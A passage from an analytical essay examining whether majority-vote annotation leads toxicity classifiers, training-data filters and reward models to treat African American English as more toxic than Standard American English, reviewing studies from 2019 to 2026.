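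Only the sentiment data recorded annotators' race. White annotators' average κ was 0.42 and Black annotators' was 0.37, a significant difference (p = 0.03) but a small one, since scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.26. The test is also hard to check, because its published degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 scores, more than the number of annotators in the dataset. The annotators judged whether texts were positive or negative, so the result doesn't show that Black annotators are outvoted more often on toxicity.

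In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) attribute the difference to the small number of Black annotators in typical pools. This is plausible and is what the worked example would predict, but Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test it.

Fleisig's team wanted to find texts on which the majority disagrees with the group that the text may harm. They trained one model to predict which group a text targets and another to predict how offensive an annotator would find it, given the annotator's demographics and survey answers. Combining the two reduced the average error in predicting the target group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59, on a scale from 0 ("not at all offensive") to 4 ("very offensive"). Annotators' ratings are therefore partly predictable from their demographics and survey answers, which would not be true if all disagreement came from carelessness.

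This method would do little for harmless AAE, because it looks for the people a text is about. A greeting between friends targets nobody, and the people best placed to judge it are those who speak its author's dialect. The team also calculated a "target offense error", which counts only texts that target-group members found at least somewhat offensive. This leaves out texts that offended most annotators but not the group itself.

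Safety ratings for chatbots show that a majority can override many judgements. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same rating, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The majority label differed from the judgement of in-house safety experts on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

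Only 33% of individual ratings were "unsafe". If every conversation had that rate, a majority of 104 raters would almost never choose "unsafe", so a large loss of "unsafe" judgements is unsurprising. The comparison doesn't establish that the experts were right. They define the rating guidelines and may have been stricter than the public.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, analysed the same conversations with annotator policy models. Each model is a short set of rules that predicts when an annotator, or the majority within a demographic group, will call a reply unsafe. A rule might be that a reply is unsafe if it changes the subject after a false claim. A group's own rules accounted for a sizeable share of the conversations that the group called unsafe and the overall majority called safe, especially in smaller groups.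 Women, white people, college graduates and Generation Z, the largest groups in their categories, had rules closer to the majority's.

Some of those overruled votes were probably mistakes. The same analysis found that some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user was abusive, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues also report using all 123 raters, including those whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of treating disagreement as noise. That criticism is fair, but not every dissenting vote is informative.

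### Judgements of harm and judgements of harmlessness

Most of this work studies annotators who found a text harmful but were outvoted. Dialect bias involves the opposite case, where annotators who understood a text to be harmless were outvoted by others who thought it toxic. Evidence that minorities are outvoted therefore does not automatically support the claim about AAE.

Majority voting discards whichever answer fewer people gave, so the rule itself isn't biased towards either one. In the DICES conversations, "unsafe" was the less common answer, so more of those votes were discarded. In Davidson's data, 77% of tweets were labelled "offensive" by majority vote, and any losing votes on them were for "neither" or "hate speech". A keyword search that returns many tweets with swearwords therefore makes it more likely that some of the discarded votes judged a tweet harmless.

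Majority voting can overrule votes in both directions within the same dataset. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied posts that five annotators had each labelled sexist or not. They compared the majority labels with labels chosen by the smaller side. Majority voting marked 31.5% of posts as sexist and minority voting 34.3%, and the team concluded that majorities may overlook some sexist posts. The annotators were unanimous on 66% of posts. If these figures describe the same posts, "sexist" votes lost on about 18% of them and "not sexist" votes on about 16%, so the two kinds of loss were nearly equal.

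Pandya and colleagues also examined 100 of the contested posts by hand and judged 69% of the disagreements to be valid differences of opinion. Casual uses of "bitch" and similar words were a common cause. Annotators who consider such a word harmless in context are in much the same position as an AAE speaker who considers "his ass" harmless.

Goyal and colleagues' data on news comments offer a little evidence that majority voting can discard "not toxic" votes. On comments where the African American and control groups disagreed strongly, the control group rated 7.2% as toxic on average and the African American group 4.5%. On comments with little disagreement, both figures were 2.3%. In a mixed panel dominated by people like the control raters, the African American raters' outvoted judgements on the disputed comments would more often have been "not toxic" than "toxic". However, the researchers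 warn against treating these differences as statistically significant, and they did not select the comments for AAE.

The distinction also matters for remedies. The rules in Oesterling and colleagues' models can only count towards "unsafe", because the team assumed that no feature of a text makes it safer. This assumption fails for AAE, where the words around "ass" can show that it is harmless. The team suggests adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that the combined model flags whatever any group considers harmful. A combined model for tweets would flag an idiom if even one group misread it as harmful, and AAE speakers' knowledge that it is harmless could never remove the flag.

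### Direct evidence on AAE

No study appears to have measured how much majority voting changes toxicity labels on AAE. That would take individual votes on AAE texts from both speakers and non-speakers, which most datasets lack. For example, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts in a hate speech dataset, but the dataset had no demographic information about the annotators.

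The closest design is the emotion study by Dorn and colleagues. For tweets with many AAE features, the team used only the three AAE speakers' answers, so the nine non-speakers could not outvote them. Because there were so few speakers, 76% of those 406 tweets had two annotators and 24% had one. When annotators gave opposite extremes, the team counted the emotion as present. Settling every tie this way in a toxicity dataset could mislabel more harmless tweets as toxic. If two in-group annotators each marked a harmless tweet as toxic 20% of the time, it would get a toxic label 36% of the time, compared with 10% under a majority vote of three such annotators.

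Researchers could use Davidson's published vote counts to partly test whether majority voting widens the gap between tweets that resemble AAE and those that don't. They would compare the two groups' average share of "offensive" votes, then the share of tweets in each group with a majority label of "offensive", and check whether the second gap is larger. This would not identify which votes came from AAE speakers or which tweets were harmless.

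## What classifiers learn from the labels

The third of the four claims is that if majority labels mark too much harmless AAE as toxic, a classifier that matches them closely should do the same. The mechanism is simple, but the gaps researchers have measured between dialects are harder to interpret because wrong labels are only one possible cause.

### How a dialect word gains weight

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, gives each word *j* a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*. It adds the weights of the words in a tweet to a constant *b*, then turns the sum into a probability *p* that the tweet is toxic:

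*s* = *b* + Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*

*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

All weights start at zero. For each tweet in the training data, the software compares *p* with the majority label *y* (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) and adds η(*y* − *p*) to the weight of every word in the tweet, where η is a small step size. Suppose most annotators marked the harmless tweet "finna be late" as offensive. Then *y* is 1 and *p* is lower, so the weights of "finna", "be" and "late" all rise. Thousands of harmless SAE tweets contain "be" and "late", and training on them lowers those weights again. Few SAE tweets contain "finna", so its weight stays high.

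By the end of training, the classifier's average prediction for tweets that contain a given word equals the share of those tweets labeled toxic (ignoring the penalty that researchers usually add to keep weights small). If 40% of the tweets with "finna" are labeled toxic, the classifier's predictions for them average 40%, whether or not the labels are right.

A dialect word can also gain weight when every label is correct. If the AAE tweets in a dataset contain many insults that are each too rare for the classifier to learn, "finna" helps the classifier predict that a tweet contains one. A high weight on "finna" therefore doesn't prove that annotators made mistakes.

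Neural classifiers often start from word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts in a large body of text. Such a classifier can apply what it learns about "finna" to a word with a similar vector, such as "tryna", even if "tryna" never appeared in the labelled tweets.

### What the threshold adds

A moderation system has to turn the probability into a yes or a no, usually by flagging everything above a fixed threshold. For example, a hypothetical classifier might have a constant of −2, a weight of 1.5 for both "finna" and "damn", and a weight of zero for every other word.

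| Tweet | *s* | Probability | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm going to be late | −2.0 | 12% | No |
| I'm finna be late | −0.5 | 38% | No |
| Damn, I'm going to be late | −0.5 | 38% | No |
| Damn, I'm finna be late | 1.0 | 73% | Yes |

The dialect word doesn't trigger a flag by itself. It uses up the margin that lets an SAE speaker swear mildly without consequence.

Thresholds also compound the effect of majority voting. In the previous section, taking the majority of five votes turned toxic-vote rates of 55% and 44% into toxic-label rates of about 59% and 39%. If two groups of tweets had these rates, a classifier that could not tell tweets within a group apart would predict a 59% chance of a toxic label for each tweet in the first group and 39% in the second. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag all of the first group and none of the second, turning an 11-point gap in votes into a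 100-point gap in decisions. The increase is smaller for real classifiers because they can tell tweets within a group apart.

The threshold matters too. In the next example, the scores of harmless tweets follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.45 for AAE and 0.35 for SAE.

| Threshold | AAE tweets flagged | SAE tweets flagged | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
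| 0.4 | 69% | 31% | 38 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 24 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.6 | 27 |

A platform that raises its toxicity threshold wrongly flags few speakers of either dialect, but nearly all of the people it still wrongly flags speak African American English (AAE).

### The 2019 experiments

Sap and colleagues trained one neural classifier on Davidson's data and another on Founta's, then tested each on tweets they had held back. They used Blodgett's detector to sort the test tweets by dialect.

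| Training labels | Test tweets | Accuracy | Wrongly marked offensive or abusive | Wrongly marked hateful | Wrongly marked "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| | SAE | 87.5% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| Founta's | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| | SAE | 82.7% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 30.5% |

The classifier marked as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that did not have the label "offensive". Some of those tweets had the label "hate speech", so this is not quite a false positive rate for non-toxic text. The classifier trained on Founta's labels also erred in favour of SAE, classifying as "none" 30.5% of the SAE tweets that had some other label. Some of these tweets may have been spam that looked like ordinary conversation.

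The classifier trained on Davidson's labels was more accurate on AAE than on SAE, even though it marked nearly half of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive. This is possible if most AAE tweets in the test data were labeled offensive, because a classifier that marked almost all AAE tweets as offensive would usually match the labels. A developer who compared only accuracy might conclude that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

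### Testing against the same labels

All the figures in that table treat the majority label as the truth, which can hide wrongful flagging. In the opening section's example, the reported rate was 20% and the true rate 36%. More generally, suppose annotators wrongly gave a toxic label to a share *e* of the harmless AAE tweets. The classifier flags a share *f*<sub>1</sub> of those and a share *f*<sub>0</sub> of the harmless tweets with correct labels. If every tweet with a non-toxic label really is harmless, then

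reported false positive rate = *f*<sub>0</sub>

true false positive rate = (1 − *e*)*f*<sub>0</sub> + *e f*<sub>1</sub>

A classifier that has learned from the labels will usually have a higher *f*<sub>1</sub> than *f*<sub>0</sub>, so the reported rate is too low. No study appears to have measured *e* or *f*<sub>1</sub> for AAE.

A classifier that fits the labels more closely can make the problem worse. A classifier that reproduced every label would have a reported false positive rate of zero in both dialects, so it would pass any fairness test that compares those rates. But if annotators had labelled 20% of harmless AAE and 5% of harmless SAE as toxic, the classifier would wrongly flag those same shares. The reported rate can also be too high, because when annotators miss an insult in AAE, a correct flag is counted as a false positive.

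Researchers can avoid testing classifiers against biased labels by having people who know the dialect label the test data, as Dorn and colleagues did in their study of emotion. Judged against labels from speakers of African American English (AAE), SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of tweets with many AAE features, compared with 25% of the other tweets. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made this error less often, but its rate was still 2.8 times as high for tweets with many AAE features as for the others. For joy, anger and disgust, the four best models agreed more with non-speakers than with speakers, so they would have looked more accurate if tested against non-speakers' labels. AAE speakers saw more anger in these tweets than non-speakers did, which should have made false detections of anger rarer. But different people labelled the two sets of tweets, and few of them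 were AAE speakers, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels, then used Perspective again to evaluate the trained models. The researchers often turned scores into labels with an ad hoc threshold such as 0.7, sometimes without reporting it. This kind of evaluation can completely hide Perspective's errors on AAE, because a model that copied them would score well for doing so.

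### Testing on other tweets

To test the classifiers outside their own datasets, Sap and colleagues applied them to two collections of tweets without toxicity labels. One was Blodgett's collection, which has estimated dialects. The other held 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 survey participants who reported their own race, including 3,184 white and 374 African American people. The table gives the average probability of a toxic class.

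| Tweets | "Offensive", trained on Davidson's labels | "Abusive", trained on Founta's labels |
|---|---|---|
| In AAE | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| In SAE | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| By African American participants | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| By white participants | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The comparison by race is useful because it doesn't depend on a detector that responds to swearwords. It shows a smaller gap, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2, although the paper's abstract gives "up to two times" for both comparisons. A smaller gap is expected because race is only a rough guide to dialect. Neither comparison controls for the content of the tweets.

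Davidson and colleagues ran a similar test in the same year with five training datasets. These were Davidson's, Founta's, Waseem and Hovy's, one that feminist and anti-racism activists labeled for Waseem, and a harassment dataset by Jennifer Golbeck's team. They trained a logistic regression on each dataset and applied it to tweets by users whose language was strongly Black-aligned or white-aligned.

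| Training labels | Class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem's | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson's | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck's | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta's | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
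| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

The results are strikingly consistent, and having activists label the data evidently didn't prevent a gap. But some of these results can't have come directly from the labels. In Davidson's data, tweets that resembled AAE were slightly less likely to be labeled hate speech, yet the classifier flagged hate speech 2.6 times as often in Black-aligned tweets. Similarly, AAE correlated negatively with the "spam" label in Founta's data, yet the classifier flagged more spam in Black-aligned tweets.

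The hate speech result probably reflects how Davidson's team collected tweets. They searched for contentious words, so these words don't distinguish AAE as sharply within the dataset as they do on Twitter at large, where the "-a" form of the n-word is fifteen times as common in Black-aligned tweets. The classifier marked more than half of the tweets containing that word as hate speech. Given the word's frequency, these tweets account for about 1.2 points of the 3.0-percentage-point gap between the two groups. The classifier was also poor at identifying hate speech. On held-out data, annotators had given a different label to 68% of the tweets it marked as hate speech.

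### Tweets that share a keyword

Davidson and colleagues also compared Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets that contain the same contentious word, to reduce differences in content. Most gaps shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets with "n*gga", the classifier trained on Davidson's labels marked 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. It marked 41.8% and 34.7%, respectively, as offensive. Among tweets with "b*tch", the classifier trained on Founta's labels marked 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hateful.

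The paper concludes that racial disparities tend to persist among tweets with the same keyword. That is true of the individual classes, but when the toxic classes are combined, the classifiers trained on Davidson's and Founta's labels flagged more than 99% of the tweets with either word, in both groups. The surrounding dialect could affect which toxic class these tweets fell into, but it could hardly affect whether they were flagged.

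AAE speakers still bear more of the consequences because they use these two words more often. But together the words account for only roughly a fifth of the gap for "offensive" in the classifier trained on Davidson's labels, and an eighth of the gap for "abusive" in the one trained on Founta's. The rest could come from other swearwords, harmless dialect words such as "finna", or real differences in hostility. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine which features drove the predictions.

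### From Perspective to its successors

The classifiers of 2019 are no longer in use, and Perspective will shut down at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can keep studying them after the shutdown.

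Jigsaw's labels will remain in use after its service ends. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

A related model, toxic-bert, was trained on data from the first of these competitions. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran it on 10,000 AAE and 10,000 SAE tweets that Blodgett's detector identified with more than 80% confidence. The mean toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE. The median for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced most of the difference.

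Ghimire reports a higher false positive rate for AAE at every threshold except the extremes, but this assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The benchmark also can't support Ghimire's claim that the model penalises people for saying the same thing in another dialect, because the two groups' tweets differ in content. Ghimire suggests that AAE is rare in the training data and that the model associates one kind of unusual language with another. If so, the increase might be similar in every category, but the AAE average was 2.4 times the SAE average for "obscene" and 1.3 times for "threat", which suggests that swearing matters more than unfamiliarity.

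*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested newer moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, including 100 with the n-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use of a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems were OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, along with four general-purpose models and Perspective.

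No system agreed reliably with the community's judgements. On the n-word, κ was negative for nearly all of them and was at most 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, though its developers built it to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. Stating in ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is allowed improved its results, but mostly by making it more lenient. The average probability it gave for a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

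The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the community, while moderation systems such as WildGuard received only the text, so some of the disagreement may reflect missing context rather than a failure to learn AAE. The audit also compares different uses of a word, not the same message in two dialects, so it can't isolate the effect of dialect.

Reclaimed slurs seem harder for classifiers than other profanity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2021 test in which four hate speech detectors classified harmless profanity almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs right. In their own tests across eleven languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that a system can look fairest in the language it handles worst if researchers report only false positives. A system that recognises little of a language may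 flag little of it, harmful or not. Tests on AAE should therefore count missed insults as well as wrongful flags.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers and companies now also use general-purpose language models to label text. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 short SAE messages and AAE versions of the same messages. Törnberg created the AAE versions by applying rules such as habitual "be" and the omission of "is". The prompts did not identify the dialect, and the models answered yes or no.

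Eighteen of the 19 models judged the AAE versions toxic more often. The mean gap was 0.091, or about nine more "yes" answers in every hundred. All 19 found more anger in AAE, with a mean gap of 0.153. Because the rules changed mainly grammar and pronunciation spellings, swearing differences can't easily explain these results. Harris's team found that grammar made almost no difference to older classifiers, but they compared AAE tweets only with each other.

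The evidence on toxicity is thin. All 20 messages expressed confrontation or frustration, so the result doesn't show that the models would flag a friendly AAE message. Each model made about 500 toxicity judgements, but on only 40 texts. Törnberg reports that the anger gap was statistically significant in nine models but gives no such count for toxicity. The models may also have been trained on much of the same text, so 18 matching results are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones. Messages built by rule may also contain more dialect features than people would normally write.

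Even a gap of this size could spread from a model's labels to a classifier trained on them, as happened with majority labels in 2019. Suppose a researcher has a model label 100,000 confrontational messages, 10,000 of them in AAE. A gap of 0.091 would add about 910 toxic labels to the AAE messages. If the researcher checked 200 random messages against human labels, about 20 would be in AAE, and the gap would produce about two extra errors among them. Two errors would be too few to notice, and they would look correct if the human annotators shared the bias.

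Polling several models would not help much if nearly all of them are biased in the same direction. Querying one model repeatedly would help even less. When Chance and Chang ran each query three times, three of the models produced nearly identical explanations every time.

### Labels, pretraining or content

Classifiers can produce a gap between dialects without pretraining. Davidson and colleagues deliberately avoided pretrained word vectors, so everything their five classifiers associated with toxicity came from the labelled tweets, and all five produced a gap. Pretraining may have added to the gap in other classifiers, but Sap and colleagues, who used pretrained vectors, report that their findings held for every type of classifier they tried in preliminary experiments.

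Differences in content clearly contribute to the gap. The ratios of about 2 come from comparing tweets that say different things, and two contentious words alone account for a noticeable part of the gap. Some of that contribution is error, since people mostly use the "-a" form of the n-word without hostility. Training labels can cause such errors, but so can a crude classifier, as the hate speech flags that contradicted Davidson's annotators show.

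There is good evidence that classifiers learn to over-flag African American English (AAE) from a pattern in the labels, but nobody has established how much of the measured gap between dialects comes from wrong labels. To find out, researchers could train the same classifier twice on the same tweets, once with the usual majority labels and once with labels from people who know AAE, then test both versions on matched messages. The difference between the two gaps would be the part due to the labels.

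Content can't explain the bias of the language models in Törnberg's study, because it was the same in both versions. Törnberg attributes the models' general devaluation of AAE to their training data. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and it can't separate the effects of training on ordinary text from those of later training on human judgements.

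## What aligned language models inherit: filtering, rewards and refusals

The fourth claim is that aligned language models inherit the annotators' error. Törnberg's experiment did not show at which stage of training models come to judge AAE more harshly. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, mostly from the web, which they usually filter beforehand. They then train the model to give replies that people prefer and to decline harmful requests. Toxicity judgements could enter at either stage. Showing that a model treats AAE worse is much easier than showing that majority labels are the reason.

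### Filtering the training text

The crudest filter deletes every page that contains a word on a list, even a friendly story that uses "ass" once. A developer can instead score each page with a toxicity classifier such as Perspective and delete those above a threshold. Quality filters keep pages that resemble a sample of good writing, usually edited, standard prose.

The toxicity classifier is the only one of these filters trained on annotators' votes. If a word list removes AAE, the fault lies with whoever compiled the list, and if a quality filter does, with the choice of sample.

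Jesse Dodge's team in 2021 and Nicholas Deas's team in 2025 both found that filters remove a disproportionate share of AAE. Summarising the later work in *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) report that AAE makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, or 70 to 1,800 per million.

Filtering need not be the whole explanation for such low shares. People write AAE mostly in informal places such as social media, so the unfiltered text may have contained little of it. When AAE is rare, a filter changes its share by roughly the ratio of two survival rates:

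share after ÷ share before ≈ (AAE documents kept) ÷ (other documents kept)

where both rates are proportions. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on the 2017 labels gives a rough idea of the size. Used as a filter against offensive text, it would keep 82.7% of Black-aligned and 93.5% of white-aligned tweets, and the AAE share would fall by only 12%.

The loss is much larger if the filter deletes whole pages. Suppose each page has ten passages, the filter deletes a page if it flags any of them, and flags on different passages are independent. It would then keep 15% of AAE pages and 51% of other pages, and the AAE share would fall by 71%. In practice, flags cluster on the same pages, which makes the loss smaller. Even with the full 71% loss, a final share of 0.007% implies that AAE made up only about 0.024% of the text before filtering.

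Tracing any of this loss to majority labels would require filtering the same web text twice, once with a classifier trained on majority labels and once with a classifier trained on AAE speakers' labels, then counting the AAE documents that only one of them removed. Haq and Saldías attribute the shortage to quality and toxicity filters in general and do not discuss how votes were combined. Perspective's effect is even harder to trace, because Jigsaw never documented its annotators.

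Models predict AAE less well than SAE, as one would expect if they had seen little of it. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine base models (models that have not yet had preference training) the same reasoning problems in AAE and SAE. The average prediction loss was about 0.56 higher for AAE. This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), so that probability was on average about 1.75 times higher in SAE.

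Yang also compared gradients, which are the changes that training on a text would make to a model's weights. If a model learned mainly from meaning, the AAE and SAE versions of a problem should produce similar gradients. Their average similarity was 0.35, where 1 means the same direction, while unrelated SAE problems scored 0.57. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters in an SAE problem gave 0.36, about the same as translating it into AAE.

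Yang concludes that AAE is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text. But the unrelated problems came from the same benchmark and presumably shared its formal style, so their similarity may come more from wording and layout than from anything about learning. Yang trained no models, so the experiment also can't show whether filtering, natural scarcity or something else made AAE hard to predict.

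### Early detoxification

Around 2021, researchers tried to make already trained language models less toxic. They either trained a model further on text that a classifier rated harmless or used a classifier to steer the model's word choices as it generated text. Steering lets toxicity labels affect the output unusually directly, because the classifier's mistakes can change any word.

In a simple version of steering, the software multiplies the model's probability for each possible word, *p*, by the classifier's estimate that the result is non-toxic, and then rescales:

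new probability ∝ *p* × (1 − *t*)<sup>α</sup>

Here *t* is the toxicity score and α sets the strength. Suppose a model continuing an AAE sentence gives "finna" a 60% probability and "going to" 40%, and the classifier wrongly scores "finna" at 0.5 and "going to" at 0.1. With α = 1, the probability of "finna" drops to 45%. With α = 3, it drops to 20%, and the model mostly continues the sentence in SAE, even though neither option is toxic.

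*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Albert Xu's team, and a paper by Johannes Welbl's team both reported in 2021 that detoxification made models worse at AAE. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) cite Xu's paper as evidence that attempts to detoxify a finished model are often brittle.

Wrong labels may explain the damage, but further training on mostly standard English could also make a model worse at AAE, even if every label were right. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the model with one trained for equally long on standard English that nobody had selected for harmlessness. They would then need to change only the labels to find out how much of the remaining damage came from majority voting.

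### How a reward model passes on a preference

Developers now rely more on preference training. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to give that reply the higher score. In the usual formulation, the reward model's probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

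where *r* is the score. Each choice pushes *r*<sub>A</sub> up and *r*<sub>B</sub> down. If annotators regularly choose an SAE reply over an equally good AAE reply, features of AAE come to lower the score.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started. In theory, the best compromise gives a reply *y* to a prompt *x* the probability

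π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) · e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/β</sup>

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model and β is the penalty for straying. Suppose a model would answer an AAE speaker in AAE 20% of the time and in SAE 80% of the time. If the SAE reply scores higher by 2β, the share of AAE replies falls to about 3%. A modest bias in the reward model can therefore almost eliminate AAE from the output.

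### Seventeen reward models

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. They removed items containing code, which left 1,843, and used 20 rules to translate the prompts and replies into AAE. Ten rules changed the grammar, for example by leaving out "is", and ten changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. AAE speakers had judged each grammar rule at least 91.4% accurate, and had rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

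Mire's team also used 2,365 pairs written by people. In most of these, the AAE text was a tweet and the SAE text was somebody's rewrite of it.

| Test | Texts | Result for the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two replies | Machine-translated | All less accurate in AAE, 12 of them significantly |
| Score the same reply in both varieties | Machine-translated | All scored SAE higher |
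| Score the same message in both varieties | Written by people | 6 scored SAE higher, 9 scored AAE higher, 2 showed no significant difference |
| Score replies to an AAE prompt | Machine-translated | All scored an SAE reply higher than an AAE reply |

Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, from starting levels between 70% and 89%. On 1,843 items, that is about 70 more wrong choices per model. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 points.

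The translations make it hard to tell how much of this drop is a reaction to AAE. In one reply, "lift each other up" became "lift eat otha up" and "diversity" became "divusity", which look more like typing errors than anything an AAE speaker would write. Blodgett's dialect detector gave the human-written AAE texts an average AAE share of 39%, but gave the translated replies only 10%. Mire's team did not test SAE texts with a similar number of misspellings, so some of the lost accuracy may come from garbled words.

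Every model preferred SAE in the machine-translated pairs, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). In the human-written pairs, preferences ranged from 0.34 in favor of SAE to 0.65 in favor of AAE. Mire's team attributed the difference partly to the human-written texts being tweets, which are unlike a chatbot's replies and had to be scored without a prompt.

Another possible explanation is that some reward models prefer unaltered text. In the machine-translated pairs, the SAE text was the original and the AAE text was the altered copy, while in the human-written pairs it was the other way round. A model that preferred unaltered text would therefore favour SAE in the first case and AAE in the second, as nine of the 17 models did. Researchers could test this by having AAE speakers write replies to typical chatbot prompts, then having other people put them into SAE.

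The type of model may matter too. Five of the 17 were language models trained by direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model. Their implied score for a reply is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. Four of the five favoured AAE in the human-written pairs, including the three models with the strongest preference for it. Because the score measures a change, it can favour AAE even if the model gives AAE a low probability both before and after training.

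The reward models consistently favour SAE replies to AAE prompts, by between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations, but this is not clearly an error. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch's team in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot as less desirable than an SAE one, including for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Favouring SAE replies might therefore give some AAE speakers what they want, but it would still be a problem if a reward model also gave lower scores to what those speakers write themselves.

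### Scores that change with the task

Yang tested ten other reward models by having each score the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in SAE and in AAE. Eight of the ten gave significantly different average scores to the two versions, but for every model, the dialect that scored higher varied by task. Averaged over the models, scores were higher for SAE on algorithm problems (by 0.43) and for AAE on logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14). The difference on mathematics was not significant. All of these effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

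Further training could also reverse the preference. One model built on Llama favoured SAE by 0.41 in its base version and AAE by 0.19 after instruction tuning (training to follow users' instructions). These results count against the idea that reward models generally penalise AAE, as we would expect if they had learned a consistent bias from annotators.

A difference between the reward model's scores for AAE and SAE problems may not affect the finished language model. Training adjusts the probabilities of different replies to the same prompt. If the reward model adds the same amount *c*(*x*) to the score of every reply to an AAE prompt *x*, each probability in the formula above is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Yang scored one answer per problem, so the experiment can't distinguish this harmless shift from a change in how the reward model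 ranks answers. The accuracy test by Mire's team is more relevant to training because it compares two replies to the same prompt.

Yang also asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and scored single tokens as answers. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in SAE texts. This seems to contradict a simple aversion to AAE vocabulary, but the result may be more about formal words than about dialect, since the SAE tokens included words like "Calculate" and "regardless", which would be strange answers in any variety.

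### Preferences are often not votes

Even a clear bias against AAE in a reward model may not come from majority voting. Annotators who compare replies choose the more helpful or less harmful one instead of labeling toxicity, so they can prefer an SAE reply because it sounds more professional, even if they don't find the AAE reply offensive.

Many preferences also involve no vote. A developer can have a single person judge each pair, or use another language model instead. According to Mire and colleagues, some preferences in RewardBench are human decisions, but others depend on which model wrote the reply, with the stronger model's reply counted as better by default. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to treat polished Standard American English as a mark of quality simply because stronger models write it more often.

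As a simpler explanation for the loss of accuracy, Mire's team suggest that the reward models were trained on hardly any AAE. They found public training data for 13 of the 17 models and ran Blodgett's detector on samples of up to 30,000 items from each dataset. The average AAE share was between 5% and 8%. The detector also gives 6% to RewardBench's own replies, which are standard prose, so these figures are close to what one would expect from data with no AAE.

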